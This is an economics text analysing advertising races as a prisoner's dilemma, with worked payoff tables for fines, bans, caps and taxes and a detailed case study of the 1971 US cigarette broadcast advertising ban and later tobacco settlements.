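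Hockey helmets are only partly a prisoner's dilemma. Some players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, which fits the dilemma, but others feared ridicule, which fades as helmets become common. *The Puck Stops Here*, by Wise and Scott, describes how helmet use in the National Hockey League went from almost zero in the mid-1960s to almost universal, and models the role of players' influence on each other. When the league made helmets compulsory in 1979, the rule covered only new players, and most of the others already wore one. The two firms would not gradually stop advertising in the same way, because each gains 10 by advertising whether or not the other has stopped.

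Schelling also asked how many players must cooperate before they gain from it. Suppose ten firms each earn 50 when none advertises, and a campaign costs 20 and takes 30 from the other nine in equal parts. If all ten advertise, each earns 30. If five sign a binding agreement to stop, they earn 33.3 each and the five outsiders earn 46.7 each. Five is the smallest group that gains, though its members earn less than the outsiders. In the contest model the smallest group is the whole industry, because a single outsider could take all the customers with a tiny campaign. Every firm would have to sign an agreement there, including firms that do not exist yet, whereas a law would cover new firms without their consent.

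The hockey league can enforce a rule without being a state because a player who refuses to follow it has nowhere comparable to play. A trade association has no such hold over its members. When Seagram broke the distillers' code, the association could not stop it from selling whisky.

### What a fine, a ban, a cap and a tax do

In the two-firm table a campaign is worth 10 to its owner whatever the rival does, so any fine above 10 makes silence the dominant strategy. With a fine of 15, profits look like this:

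| | Firm B holds back | Firm B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 45 |
| Firm A advertises | A 45, B 20 | A 15, B 15 |

If the fine is large enough, both firms stop advertising and neither ever pays it. Together they earn 40 more a year, so they could cover enforcement costs of up to 40 without losing money. The expected fine has to exceed 10, so if the state catches only one campaign in four, the fine itself has to exceed 40. A fine that is too small leaves the firms worse off than no fine, because with a fine of 5 both would keep advertising and earn 25 each.

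The contest model, with V = 100 and two firms, needs a heavier penalty. A firm that advertises alone takes its rival's half of the market for almost nothing, so a flat fine must be at least 50 to stop both firms from advertising. A ban that the firms obey restores their profits to 50 each. Under a cap of 10, each firm would like to spend 21.6 against its rival's 10, so each spends the full 10, keeps half the market and earns 40. Below the 25 that each firm would spend without a cap, lowering the cap by 1 raises each firm's profit by 1.

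A tax works differently. Suppose a firm must pay the state 1 for every 1 it spends on campaigns, a tax of 100%. Its profit is now

100 × a/(a + b) − 2a,

and in equilibrium each firm's campaign costs 12.5, half of what it was. But the firm also pays 12.5 in tax, so its outlay is still 25 and so is its profit. Market shares in this model depend only on the ratio of the two budgets, and the tax shrinks both alike. Raising the rate doesn't help. At 900%, each firm spends 2.5 on its campaign and pays 22.5 in tax.

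The state now collects the money that the firms used to spend cancelling out each other's advertisements. Pigou would have counted that as a gain to the community, but the firms earn exactly what they did before. They benefit only if the state returns the revenue, and how much they benefit depends on the method. If each firm receives the tax its rival paid, each earns 37.5. If the state splits the revenue evenly, each firm knows it will get back half of its own tax, so it advertises more, and each earns 33.3. If each firm gets back all of its own tax, the tax has no effect.

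| Measure | Each firm's campaign | Each firm's tax | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Cap of 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 100% tax, state keeps it | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 100% tax, pooled and split | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 100% tax, paid to the rival | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

A tax leaves profits unchanged only in markets where a firm that doesn't advertise sells nothing. If each firm also gets free visibility from its shops and packaging, worth 5 units of advertising, then without a tax each spends 20 and earns 30. A 100% tax cuts each firm's spending to 7.5, or 15 including the tax, and raises its profit to 35, even though the state keeps the revenue. At 400%, the firms stop advertising and earn 50 each. In the two-firm table, where a firm spends either 20 on a campaign or nothing, a 100% tax acts as a fine of 20 and ends the campaigns at once.

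### Does the enforcer have to be the state?

The political theorist Michael Taylor objected in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987) that the case for the state assumes a game played once. He writes that Hobbes in effect considered only the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher David Hume treated cooperation as a problem that unfolds over time, in which people discount future benefits, and he also saw that group size matters. In his example, two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand cannot, because each will try to leave the work to the rest.

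This objection is strong against the usual story about advertisers, because they are few and compete every year. Two patient firms can both hold down their advertising if each threatens to retaliate when the other advertises more, though nothing guarantees that they will reach such an arrangement.

The two kinds of penalty can also work together. Suppose the firms in the table have a discount factor of 0.2, which makes them too impatient for retaliation alone to sustain a truce. The state then needs a fine of only 4 per campaign, instead of more than 10, because a firm that cheats also loses the truce. Taylor's point therefore still applies in part, since retaliation reduces the amount of coercion the firms need even where some is still necessary.

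Ostrom questioned a different premise, that coercion has to come from above. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that have managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations under their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them. The villagers themselves ran the kind of mutual coercion Hardin wanted.

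A handful of large firms could copy much of this, since they know who belongs to the group, can count each other's commercials, and could pay a monitor. However, Ostrom also found that such arrangements last when outside authorities let people make their own rules. Competition authorities exist partly to stop rival firms from doing so, as the broadcasters learned with their code.

Another critic, the economist Ronald Coase, argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that people who harm each other can often bargain their way to a better arrangement, and will do so if bargaining is easy enough. Two firms can bargain easily, and they know their own business better than a regulator does. In the growing market described earlier, a modest advertising budget earns the firms more than a complete ban. Firms that negotiated would have every reason to look for that budget, but a legislature might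 well pass the ban.

Bargaining can also satisfy firms that a uniform law would not. In the earlier example of rivals with different margins, the stronger firm earns 169 and the weaker 6 while they advertise, and they earn 150 and 50 if they stop. The stronger firm would oppose a ban because it would lose 19. But if the weaker firm paid it 30 a year to stop, they would earn 180 and 20, and both would be better off.

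Coase's bargain still needs an enforcer, because the stronger firm could take the money and then advertise anyway. The state therefore remains necessary, but it enforces a rule the firms wrote instead of writing the rule itself. For advertisers, the obstacle is that courts may refuse to enforce such an agreement.

### Who controls the enforcer?

Hobbes says that covenants without the sword are only words, so his solution has to explain what holds people to the covenant that creates the sovereign. *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame* treats the agreement to obey a sovereign as a prisoner's dilemma in its own right, and asks whether endless repetition solves it. But if repetition can make people keep their promise to obey a sovereign, one has to explain why it couldn't have made them keep their original promises to each other.

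The regress is a serious problem for an account of how government begins. It matters little for advertisers, because they live under a state that already maintains courts and tax inspectors for many other reasons. A firm that ignored an advertising ban would risk punishment by the state, whether or not its rivals were willing to punish it.

The firms have to get the law passed, and lobbying is also a collective effort that each would rather leave to the others. Olson's exception for small groups applies here. In the two-firm table, a ban is worth 20 a year to each firm, or 200 today at an interest rate of 10%, so either would pay for the whole lobbying campaign if it cost less than 200 and the other refused to help. Millions of customers with a few cents each at stake would find it harder to organize.

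Public-choice economists object that the politicians and officials who enforce the rules have interests of their own. Pigou had raised this concern before them. Medema (2006), in *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"*, discusses a 1935 lecture in which Pigou said that a market failure makes only a prima facie case for state action, and that this "only takes us a little way". He said we must also know whether the government in question can choose the right measure and carry it out, and whether its members can resist bribes and "the pressure of powerful interests". He feared that the strong would be the most likely to get the state's help. As a partial remedy, he suggested specialist boards whose members would serve long terms out of reach of the voters.

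Pigou's worry applies strongly to a market of a few large firms. Suppose a regulator can set unequal caps on advertising, and a firm earns 40 a year more when the caps favor it than when they favor its rival. Both firms will lobby for the favor, and if their lobbying follows the contest model, each will spend a quarter of the prize, or 10 a year. Together they would waste 20 of the 50 a year that a ban could have saved them. A rule that treats all firms alike gives them less to fight over, which is an argument for a crude ban over finely adjusted caps, even if the caps would be more profitable in theory.

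### Consent and justification

Even if every firm in a market would vote for a ban, it doesn't follow that the state ought to impose one, because the five steps apply just as well to price fixing. Two shops would both earn more if both charged a high price, but each gains by undercutting the other, and their promises do not bind. A fine on discounts would solve their problem, and both shops would consent to it, but their customers would pay higher prices. Similarly, the original prisoners, Tanya and Cinque, would consent to a gang boss who punished anyone who confessed, because each would be better off.

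Schelling noted in a footnote that organizing cooperation is "their problem, not necessarily ours", because the players may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators organizing a monopoly. Pigou set stricter limits on what economists could settle. In the lecture that Medema describes, he said that in economics proper "the word ought has no place". In another lecture from the same period, he left it to ethics to decide whose welfare a policy should serve.

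The firms' consent shows that a ban would benefit them, but whether it would be good overall also depends on people outside the game, such as buyers, newcomers and broadcasters. The case for a limit can even rest entirely on the effects on these outsiders. The economists Edward Glaeser and Gergely Ujhelyi model advertising that misleads consumers into buying too much. They find that if all advertising is misinformation, a tax or a limit on its quantity gives the best result for society, whether or not the advertisers would vote for it.

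A firm's support for a ban or opposition to it doesn't settle whether the ban is justified. The stronger of the two unequal rivals would vote against a ban because it would lose 19 a year, and the weaker would vote for it because it would gain 44. Neither vote is evidence of how a ban would affect their customers.

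## What happened when the United States took cigarette advertising off the air?

American cigarette companies are the usual example of state enforcement because they asked for something close to it. In 1969 they offered to withdraw jointly from radio and television advertising, and Congress responded with a ban that took effect on 2 January 1971. It is harder to show that the ban freed them from a prisoner's dilemma, because free anti-smoking messages went off the air with the commercials.

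Six firms sold more than 99% of American cigarettes: R. J. Reynolds, Philip Morris, American Tobacco, Brown and Williamson, Lorillard, and Liggett and Myers. They had little room to compete on price. The political scientist Doron, in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979), put their profit at about 1.5 cents a pack, so a firm that cut its price by one cent would have given up two thirds of its profit. They competed through advertising instead, and Doron thought its main purpose was to move smokers from one brand to another. He quoted a Philip Morris executive, Frank Saunders, who said in October 1971 that television advertising "was never designed to create new smokers", though a cigarette executive had good reason to say so whether or not it was true.

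### Frightening the customers

The companies' rivalry had already harmed them in ways beyond the money they spent on advertising. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) traced the problem back to the 1920s, when smokers worried about coughs and sore throats and each brand claimed to cause fewer of them. Old Gold's slogan, for example, was "Not a cough in a carload". Such slogans might sell Old Golds, but they also reminded everybody that cigarettes made people cough.

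From 1950, medical studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette advertising about health became much more alarming. In 1952 Lorillard launched Kent, a filter cigarette that it said gave sensitive smokers "real health protection". Philip Morris promised to take "the fear out of smoking". Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8% in 1953 and another 6.1% in 1954.

A small firm can gain from advertising like this even when it hurts the industry. Suppose industry sales total 100, and a frightening campaign drives away 5% of every firm's sales, cutting the total to 95, but wins the advertiser 2 from its rivals. A firm with sales of 6 loses 0.3 because some of its own customers quit, but gains 2 from its rivals, so it ends up with 7.7. A firm with sales of 40 loses 2 and gains 2, so it gets nothing for the money it spent on the campaign.

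The companies' behavior fits this reasoning. Reynolds and American Tobacco, which together had 59% of the market in 1952, never used fear in their advertising. The other four companies, whose shares ranged from 6% to 20%, did. *Business Week* wrote in December 1953, "No one will put his guns on the table until the others do." When Philip Morris tried softer advertising, its sales faltered and it went back to fear. Brown and Williamson, which relied most on filter cigarettes, was the only one of the six to sell more in 1954.

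Calfee blamed the advertising for much of the slump, since stronger medical evidence in 1957 and the early 1960s hurt sales less. That is suggestive, but the first news that cigarettes might be deadly could easily have shocked people more than later confirmation did.

The FTC ended the episode. In the 1940s it had sued the companies over health claims, but the resulting orders named particular brands, so a company could make similar claims for a new one. In September 1954 it told all the major manufacturers that it planned to prohibit references to throats, lungs, nerves and doctors, as well as claims about tar and nicotine that lacked scientific proof. Its legal power to do this was doubtful, and it relied on the companies to comply. They complied almost at once, and the frightening advertisements had gone by the time the FTC formally published its guides in September 1955. Sales recovered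 that year.

The truce broke down in 1957, when new tests showed that most filter cigarettes were no lower in tar than unfiltered ones. The smaller companies improved their filters and advertised the results, in what the trade called the "Tar Derby". Average tar and nicotine levels had fallen by nearly 40% by the end of 1959, according to Calfee's *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*. Early in 1960 the FTC negotiated an end to these claims too, on the grounds that nobody could yet prove that less tar meant less cancer. Calfee thought this left smokers worse off, because the companies stopped competing to make cleaner cigarettes.

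The industry adopted its own advertising code in 1965, which discouraged the same claims, but the code held only while the FTC's policy supported it. In 1966 the FTC reversed its policy and allowed companies to advertise tar levels. Two of the smaller firms soon left the code and began advertising them, although many in the industry thought that such advertising hurt all the companies.

### Free messages against smoking

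The Surgeon General reported in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. The law required a warning on every pack from 1966, but Doron found that the warnings had no significant effect on sales.

A ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, mattered more. Its Fairness Doctrine required stations that aired one side of a controversial issue to air the other side too. In 1967 the FCC applied the doctrine to cigarette commercials, so stations that ran them had to broadcast anti-smoking messages for free. Between 1968 and 1970, stations gave these messages airtime worth an estimated $50 million a year.

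Smoking had already been declining. By Doron's figures, consumption per person fell by an average of 1.6% a year from 1964 to 1970, and by 2.6% a year in the three years when the messages were on the air. That implies a fall of only about 0.9% a year from 1964 to 1967.

The messages changed the companies' game, because stations had to run them for as long as anyone was advertising cigarettes. A company that withdrew alone would lose customers to its rivals and still have to put up with the messages. Suppose that in the two-firm example from the beginning, the messages cut the total margin by 8%, from 100 to 92, if either firm advertises. This is roughly the fall in smoking per person over the three years, so it blames the messages for all of it. Profits then look like this:

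| | Firm B holds back | Firm B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 18.4, B 53.6 |
| Firm A advertises | A 53.6, B 18.4 | A 26, B 26 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a truce would be easier to keep. A firm now gains only 3.6 instead of 10 by advertising alone, and each firm loses 24 instead of 20 when both advertise. If the messages cut the margin by more than 12.5%, a firm that advertised alone would earn less than the 50 it earns under a truce. The game would then become a stag hunt, and the firms would need only a way to stop at the same time.

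### The offer

In 1968 the brokers Smith, Barney and Company sent investors a report on the effects of a ban on cigarette commercials. They concluded that the companies had good reason to stop advertising on the air voluntarily, because they could use the savings to buy other businesses. They estimated that a ban in force that year would have raised earnings per share by about 25% at Reynolds and by more than 60% at Liggett and Myers and at Lorillard, gains that no company could have made by stopping alone.

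In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, who chaired the executive committee of the industry's Tobacco Institute, told the Senate that the companies would stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970, when their main airtime contracts ran out, or sooner if the broadcasters released them. In return, the companies wanted an exemption from the antitrust laws.

The companies turned down two slower alternatives. The National Association of Broadcasters wanted to phase out the commercials over four years from January 1970, and the FTC proposed to end them in 1971. Under a phase-out, the companies would have kept paying for commercials that offset each other, and stations would presumably have kept running the anti-smoking messages.

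In April 1970 Congress passed a ban that covered every company, instead of an exemption. An exemption would have let the six companies make an agreement, but it would not have bound a seventh company or stopped one of the six from going back on the air.

Some House members saw that the bill might help the cigarette industry. Brock Adams, John Dingell and a colleague called it "sweeping carte blanche protection for a particular industry", and Bob Eckhardt said it "would cut off debate on the hazards of smoking". Doron concluded that the industry had deliberately obtained a regulation that served its own purposes.

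The companies offered to stop, but they were under pressure. They had competed through advertising for decades, yet they made the offer only about a year and a half after messages against smoking began to air, which suggests that the messages did more to prompt it than the competition did. Politicians and regulators were also already discussing restrictions, so the companies may have hoped to get better terms by moving first.

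### Spending and sales after the ban

According to the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023), cigarette companies spent $361 million on advertising and promotion in 1970, the last year before the ban. They spent $207 million of this on television and $12 million on radio, together 61% of the total.

Doron found that the companies spent about $80 million less in 1971 than in 1970. If his figures are comparable with the FTC's, they moved about $140 million of their $220 million broadcast budget into other media and promotions that year. Between 1970 and 1975, newspaper advertising rose from $14 million to $104 million, magazine advertising from $50 million to $131 million, and outdoor advertising from $7 million to $84 million. Total spending in 1975 was $491 million, about the same as in 1970 in real terms, since consumer prices had risen by almost 40%. In 1976 spending was $639 million,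 well above the 1970 level even after inflation.

The contest model does not produce this pattern. Suppose the ban forces two firms to use media in which a dollar wins half as many customers. Each firm's share still depends only on how its budget compares with its rival's, so each keeps spending 25. If the firms also get visibility from shops and packaging, worth 5 units of television advertising, each spends 20 before the ban and 15 after it. Spending therefore either stays the same or falls and stays down.

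Spending could recover only if something changed over time. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, built a model in which the companies' positions change from year to year, and estimated it from internal company data made public through lawsuits against the industry. The model reproduces both the sharp fall in spending and the recovery. The 2013 journal version attributes 74% of the rise after the ban to changes in the industry over time and the other 26% to learning, presumably about how to sell cigarettes without commercials.

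Spending can fall and then recover because of lasting goodwill from the old commercials. If smokers remember the commercials for a few years, each firm gets free visibility. Suppose this is worth 10 to each firm in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. If the firms think only about the current year, each spends 15, then 20, then 22.5. The saving disappears as people forget the commercials.

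Cigarette sales grew by about 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban, from 534 billion cigarettes in 1970 to 603 billion in 1975. Most of the growth came from a larger population, though Doron took it as a sign that the ban had failed. According to figures in *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998), cigarettes smoked per adult rose from 3,985 to 4,122. That is a rise of 3.4%, while the number of adults grew by about 9%. But smoking per person had been falling before the ban, so even a small rise was a marked change.

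### Did the companies gain?

Economists have looked for the effect of the ban in the companies' profits, their share prices and the way they competed. They disagree.

| Study | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) | Share prices around news of the ban | Companies gained |
| Johnson and others (1991) | Share prices around news of the ban | No gain |
| Eckard (1991) | Measures of competition and profit before and after the ban | Less competition, higher profits |
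| Lamdin (1999) | Share prices around news of the ban | No gain |
| Gallet (1999) | Model of supply and demand | Advertising had sharpened competition before the ban, but had no significant effect on demand |
| Bihari and Seldon (2006) | Estimates of firms' market power, 1952–1984 | Ban reduced market power |

The three studies of share prices are event studies, which compare a company's share return around a piece of news with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. If investors thought the ban would raise profits, tobacco shares should have beaten the market when the ban became more likely.

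News about the ban came out gradually, which makes its effect on share prices hard to test. Investors could read Smith, Barney's predictions in 1968, hear the industry's offer in 1969 and watch Congress vote in 1970. Suppose the ban was worth 10% of a company's share price, and investors already thought it 80% likely to pass. Its passage would then raise the price by only about 2%, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily movements. A study's result therefore depends on which dates the researchers choose. Bad news about smoking and health often came out of the same hearings, and could have lowered share prices just as the prospect of a ban was raising them.

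Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, treated the ban as a natural experiment. He assumed that it made the industry's advertising less effective, compared several indicators of competition before and after it, and found that competition had weakened. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the ban's effects from those of other changes at about the same time. Anti-smoking messages ended when the commercials did, low-tar brands were growing, and the federal government introduced wage and price controls in August 1971.

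Gallet (1999), in *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior*, used a different method and reached a compatible result. Advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after 1971, but before the ban it made the companies compete harder. This is close to the standard example of advertising as a prisoner's dilemma. Roberts and Samuelson, by contrast, found that advertising from 1971 to 1982 mainly enlarged the market. Both findings could be right if commercials intensified competition more than the print advertising that replaced them, much of which promoted the new low-tar cigarettes.

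Bihari and Seldon (2006), in *The Effect of Government Advertising Policies on the Market Power*, found that the ban reduced the companies' market power, their ability to charge more than it costs to make another pack. That conflicts with Eckard's conclusion about competition, but it is compatible with higher profits. Suppose commercials had built brand loyalty, and without them smokers switched more readily. A firm's margin might then fall from 100 to 90 while its advertising bill fell from 50 to 30. Its profit would rise from 50 to 60 even though it had less market power.

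The studies therefore don't establish how much the companies gained, or even that all of them gained. The companies' savings on advertising in 1971 are much better documented than any lasting change in their profits.

### Why the best level might have been zero

Economists have also calculated which combination of inputs would have sold the same number of cigarettes at the lowest cost. They used yearly industry-wide data from 1963 to 2002 on labor, capital and materials, and on broadcast, print and other marketing.

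The researchers used a technique called data envelopment analysis. For each year, they found the cheapest mix of inputs that could have sold at least as many cigarettes as the industry sold that year, considering only mixes that the industry used in some year, averages of those mixes, and more wasteful versions of them. They then compared what the companies spent on each input with what they would have spent on it in the cheapest mix. If television took 10% of costs in a given year and 0% in the cheapest mix, the companies were spending too much on television.

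Before the ban, the companies spent too much on broadcasting and too little on print and other marketing. The cheapest mix included no broadcast advertising. After the ban, the average inefficiency from using the wrong mix of inputs fell by about 89%. The researchers concluded from the heavy spending on commercials that the companies had been in a prisoner's dilemma, and that the ban had coordinated them.

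The sales figures explain much of this result. In 1970 the industry sold 534 billion cigarettes and spent $220 million on broadcasting. In 1971 it sold 547 billion with no commercials and a smaller total advertising budget. If its other costs were about the same, the 1971 mix looks better and the 1970 commercials look like waste. But the six inputs leave out two other changes, the growth in the number of adults and the end of the messages against smoking, so the calculation may attribute to the new mix sales that it didn't produce.

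Industry totals also can't show what a company would have lost by stopping alone. If each company would have gained by cutting its own commercials, the industry was overspending by mistake and didn't need a ban to stop. Spending after 1971 counts against this explanation, because the ban let every company see how it did with less advertising, and within five years they were spending as much as before. Philip Morris's trouble when it softened its advertising in the 1950s also counts against it, though that change was in what the advertisements said, not how many there were.

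### The end of the messages against smoking

Doron explained the companies' success differently. Once cigarette commercials were gone, the FCC could no longer require stations to carry anti-smoking messages. He argued that these messages had been the main reason people were smoking less, and that the industry gained by getting rid of them. The timing fits, since smoking per person fell fastest while the messages were on the air and rose slightly after they ended.

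By Doron's figures, sales rose by 13 billion cigarettes, or 650 million packs, between 1970 and 1971. At a profit of 1.5 cents a pack, the extra sales earned roughly $10 million, while the companies saved $80 million on advertising. Most of the first-year gain therefore came from spending less on advertising.

By 1975 the order had probably reversed. The companies were spending as much on advertising as in 1970, so they were no longer saving money. If smoking per adult had continued to fall by 2.6% a year, the industry would have sold about 510 billion cigarettes in 1975 instead of 603 billion. The extra 4.6 billion packs were worth about $70 million a year at the same profit per pack.

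That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the messages caused the whole decline and that their effect would have continued at the same rate. Smokers were also reacting to the Surgeon General's report, and Doron himself attributed part of the later growth in sales to low-tar cigarettes. But the estimate of the saving may be too low, since spending might have risen faster if the companies could still have bought commercials.

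The companies still faced a prisoner's dilemma after the anti-smoking messages began. Each company's commercials helped to keep the messages on the air, and the messages harmed all six companies, so no company could escape them alone. But the messages make the ban a poor test of whether rival campaigns cancel out, because in 1971 the companies also escaped the harm from messages that the FCC had begun requiring three years earlier.

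Another lasting benefit Doron listed was that a new company could hardly enter a national market without advertising nationally. Almost twenty years after Doron, Bulow and Klemperer also thought that the advertising restrictions, the fear of lawsuits and smokers' brand loyalty had together severely hindered large-scale entry. They did not think production costs were the obstacle. Philip Morris, with half the market, made a pack for only 5 cents less than Lorillard, which had less than a tenth of it.

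The established companies' market shares shifted even though newcomers were kept out. Philip Morris rose from 9% of the market in 1952 to 49% in 1997, while Liggett and Myers fell from 20% to about 1%.

### The 1998 settlement

In the 1990s the states sued the cigarette companies over the cost of treating smokers. The companies, most of the states and the lawyers agreed on a national settlement in June 1997, but it needed legislation, which failed in the Senate a year later. In November 1998 the companies reached a smaller agreement with 46 states. They promised to pay billions of dollars a year indefinitely and to give up outdoor advertising, cartoon characters and clothing with cigarette logos.

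The advertising limits probably cost the companies little. Smokers tend to stay loyal to a brand, so companies compete hard for new smokers. Bulow and Klemperer argued that this competition used up nearly all the profit those smokers would bring later. Rules that stopped every company from competing for new smokers would therefore hardly hurt shareholders. In 1997 the companies spent about 28 cents a pack on marketing and earned 33 cents in operating profit.

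Bulow and Klemperer thought the payments mattered more, because they could help the companies raise prices together. They used an estimate that a 10% price rise reduces cigarette sales by only about 4%. At that rate, a united industry would have raised prices much further, so the companies must still have been competing on price. Under the national settlement, the companies would each have raised prices to cover payments that rose and fell with their sales. They would have lost about $1 billion a year in profit, while the government collected about $13 billion, mostly from smokers. The FTC objected to a clause that would have exempted the deal from antitrust law.

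Ciliberto and Kuminoff (2010), in *Public Policy and Market Competition*, calculated that by 2002 the state settlements worked like a tax of 44 cents a pack, but that the average price had risen by more than a dollar since 1997, not counting increases in state and federal taxes. They used sales of 291 kinds of pack and carton in five supermarkets in Knoxville, Tennessee, from 1993 to 2002 to estimate what smokers would pay, then predicted prices if the companies competed and if they colluded.

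Before the settlement, actual prices were below all the predictions, which fits the price war Philip Morris started in April 1993 by cutting Marlboro's price 40 cents a pack. After the settlement, prices were consistent with collusion among companies that planned ahead. The evidence comes from one city and depends on assumptions about how well the companies could foresee prices, and prices that look collusive do not prove an agreement. Still, the settlement may have ended a price war much as the broadcast ban interrupted an advertising race. The states also charge companies that did not sign, which makes it harder for a newcomer to undercut the others.

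### From commercials to discounts

The companies followed the settlement's ban on outdoor advertising, and their spending on outdoor ads fell from $295 million in 1998 to $54 million in 1999 and $9 million in 2000. But total marketing spending rose again, more than doubling to a record $15.1 billion by 2003.

| Year | Marketing spending | Cigarettes sold | Spending per pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $0.36 billion | 534 billion | 1.4 cents |
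| 1975 | $0.49 billion | 603 billion | 1.6 cents |
| 1980 | $1.24 billion | 628 billion | 4.0 cents |
| 1990 | $3.99 billion | 524 billion | 15 cents |
| 1998 | $6.73 billion | 459 billion | 29 cents |
| 2003 | $15.15 billion | 361 billion | 84 cents |
| 2022 | $8.01 billion | 174 billion | 92 cents |

The table combines the FTC's spending and sales figures, without adjusting for inflation.

Cigarette companies now spend most of their marketing money on price discounts rather than on advertising in the usual sense. These discounts are payments to shops and wholesalers so that they charge smokers less. They made up 71% of the spending in 2003 and 86% in 2022, the latest year for which the FTC has published figures. In 2022 the companies paid $5.74 billion in discounts to retailers and $1.14 billion to wholesalers. Together with other payments to retailers and wholesalers, for such things as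 stocking and displaying a brand, discounts made up 96% of the total. The CDC calculates that the companies spent about $278 that year for every adult smoker.

Discounts can be a prisoner's dilemma for the companies too. But a campaign that only cancels out a rival's campaign uses up money, while a discount passes at least some of it on to smokers. Adding the two costs together therefore overstates the waste. The discounts, which came to about 42 cents a pack in 2002, also mean that the companies were not cooperating fully even when their prices looked collusive.

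In 2022, the companies spent about $300 million on all other cigarette marketing, including magazines, signs, coupons and websites. The equivalent figure in 1970 was about $327 million, and consumer prices have risen more than sevenfold since then.

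## Who else gains or loses when firms stop advertising?

When economists say that a prisoner's dilemma leaves everyone worse off, they mean everyone playing it. Tanya and Cinque both go to prison, but the prosecutor gets two convictions and local banks face two fewer robbers. An advertising race also affects people other than the competing firms, and some of them may gain from it.

When the two shops undercut each other, the outsiders who gain are their customers. Suppose the shops sell the same goods to 100 customers, who all go to the cheaper shop. A shop earns 1 per sale at the high price and 0.6 at the low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 50. A shop that cuts its price alone takes all the customers and earns 60, and if both cut, each earns 30. These payoffs match the advertisers', except that a shop that keeps the high price alone earns nothing. When both cut, the shops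 lose 40 in total and the customers save 40, or 0.4 each. The law forbids the shops to agree on the high price because their customers would pay more.

The two advertisers also lose 40 between them, but that money pays for studios, airtime and salaries. If buyers get nothing from the campaigns, a ban frees 40 for other uses. If the campaigns help buyers find lower prices, a ban works more like a price agreement between the firms.

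### Is a persuaded buyer better off?

Economists have three main accounts of why people respond to advertising, which Bagwell calls the persuasive, informative and complementary views. In the persuasive view, advertising changes what people want. Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1950 that people's purchases can't be used to measure how much advertising they want, because sellers give it away to sell something else. He accepted that advertising provides some information, but thought it a wasteful way to do so because the information comes from an interested party.

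Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, gave this suspicion a precise form. Suppose a firm with no rivals sells 100 units at 10 each, and each unit costs 5 to make. A campaign costing 15 lets it sell 102 units at 10.10. Its margin rises from 500 to 520.2, so it ends up 5.2 better off. But the buyers of the first 100 units now pay 10 more for the same goods, and the last two units are worth about what their buyers pay. Taken together, people are 4.8 worse off. For any small campaign,

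change in total welfare = change in profit − units sold × rise in price.

A firm at its most profitable budget gains nothing from its last dollar of advertising. If that dollar raises the price at all, it makes people worse off overall, so the firm is advertising too much. Dixit and Norman found that the case that there is too much advertising is even stronger when the firm has rivals.

Franklin Fisher and John McGowan replied that the calculation leaves out part of the buyers' gain, because people may enjoy a product more when a firm advertises it, for instance because it brings prestige. If each of the first 100 units is now worth 0.30 more to its buyer, that adds 30, and the campaign leaves people 25.2 better off. Dixit and Norman exclude this gain because they use the same tastes to value the situations before and after the campaign.

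Carl Shapiro (not the Shapiro who studied antidepressants) objected in a 1980 comment, also called *Advertising and Welfare*, that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer. The two extra units might go to people who had never heard of the product and value it at 30 each. They would gain 39.8 between them, and people would be 35 better off overall. So the same campaign, with the same sales and profit, can be harmful or beneficial depending on how it changed what buyers knew or wanted.

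The complementary view, which is closest to Fisher and McGowan's, holds that advertising leaves people's tastes unchanged and that people consume advertisements along with the product. *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) develops this view in detail. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares the advertisement and the product to movies and popcorn, since each makes people want the other more. An advertisement is a "good" if people would pay to see it and a "bad" if they would have to be paid to see it. A firm without rivals advertises too little if people like its advertisements and more of them would not raise its price, because it can't charge for all the enjoyment they provide. In other cases, Becker and Murphy conclude, whether firms advertise too much or too little depends on how the advertisements affect people, how much competition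 there is, and what happens to prices and sales.

In *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, the economist John Quiggin (2006) uses Becker and Murphy's own test against most advertising. He points out that people wouldn't watch most television commercials without programs in between, which makes the commercials "bads". He adds that an advertisement can also raise demand by making people dissatisfied with what they own or by making a competing product seem worse. Becker did not dispute that many advertisements make people feel worse, and said this was in some ways easier to reconcile with how consumers behave.

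Buyers who will pay 0.30 more for a product may like it more, or they may have come to like the alternatives less. Their spending doesn't show which. The second possibility leads rivals into a race to change buyers' tastes. If two sneaker companies each make the other's shoes look dull, buyers may end up liking neither pair more than before.

### When advertising informs buyers

The informative view became influential in the 1960s, largely through economists in Chicago. People often don't know what is on sale, where, or at what price, and finding out takes time. Advertising saves them some of that time, so it should make markets more competitive.

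In 1964, Lester Telser tested whether advertising protects established firms by checking whether a few firms dominated the industries that advertised most. Across 42 consumer-goods industries, he found little sign that they did. In food, soap and cosmetics, market shares were less stable where firms advertised more. This instability also counts against the simplest model of an advertising race, in which campaigns leave every firm's share unchanged.

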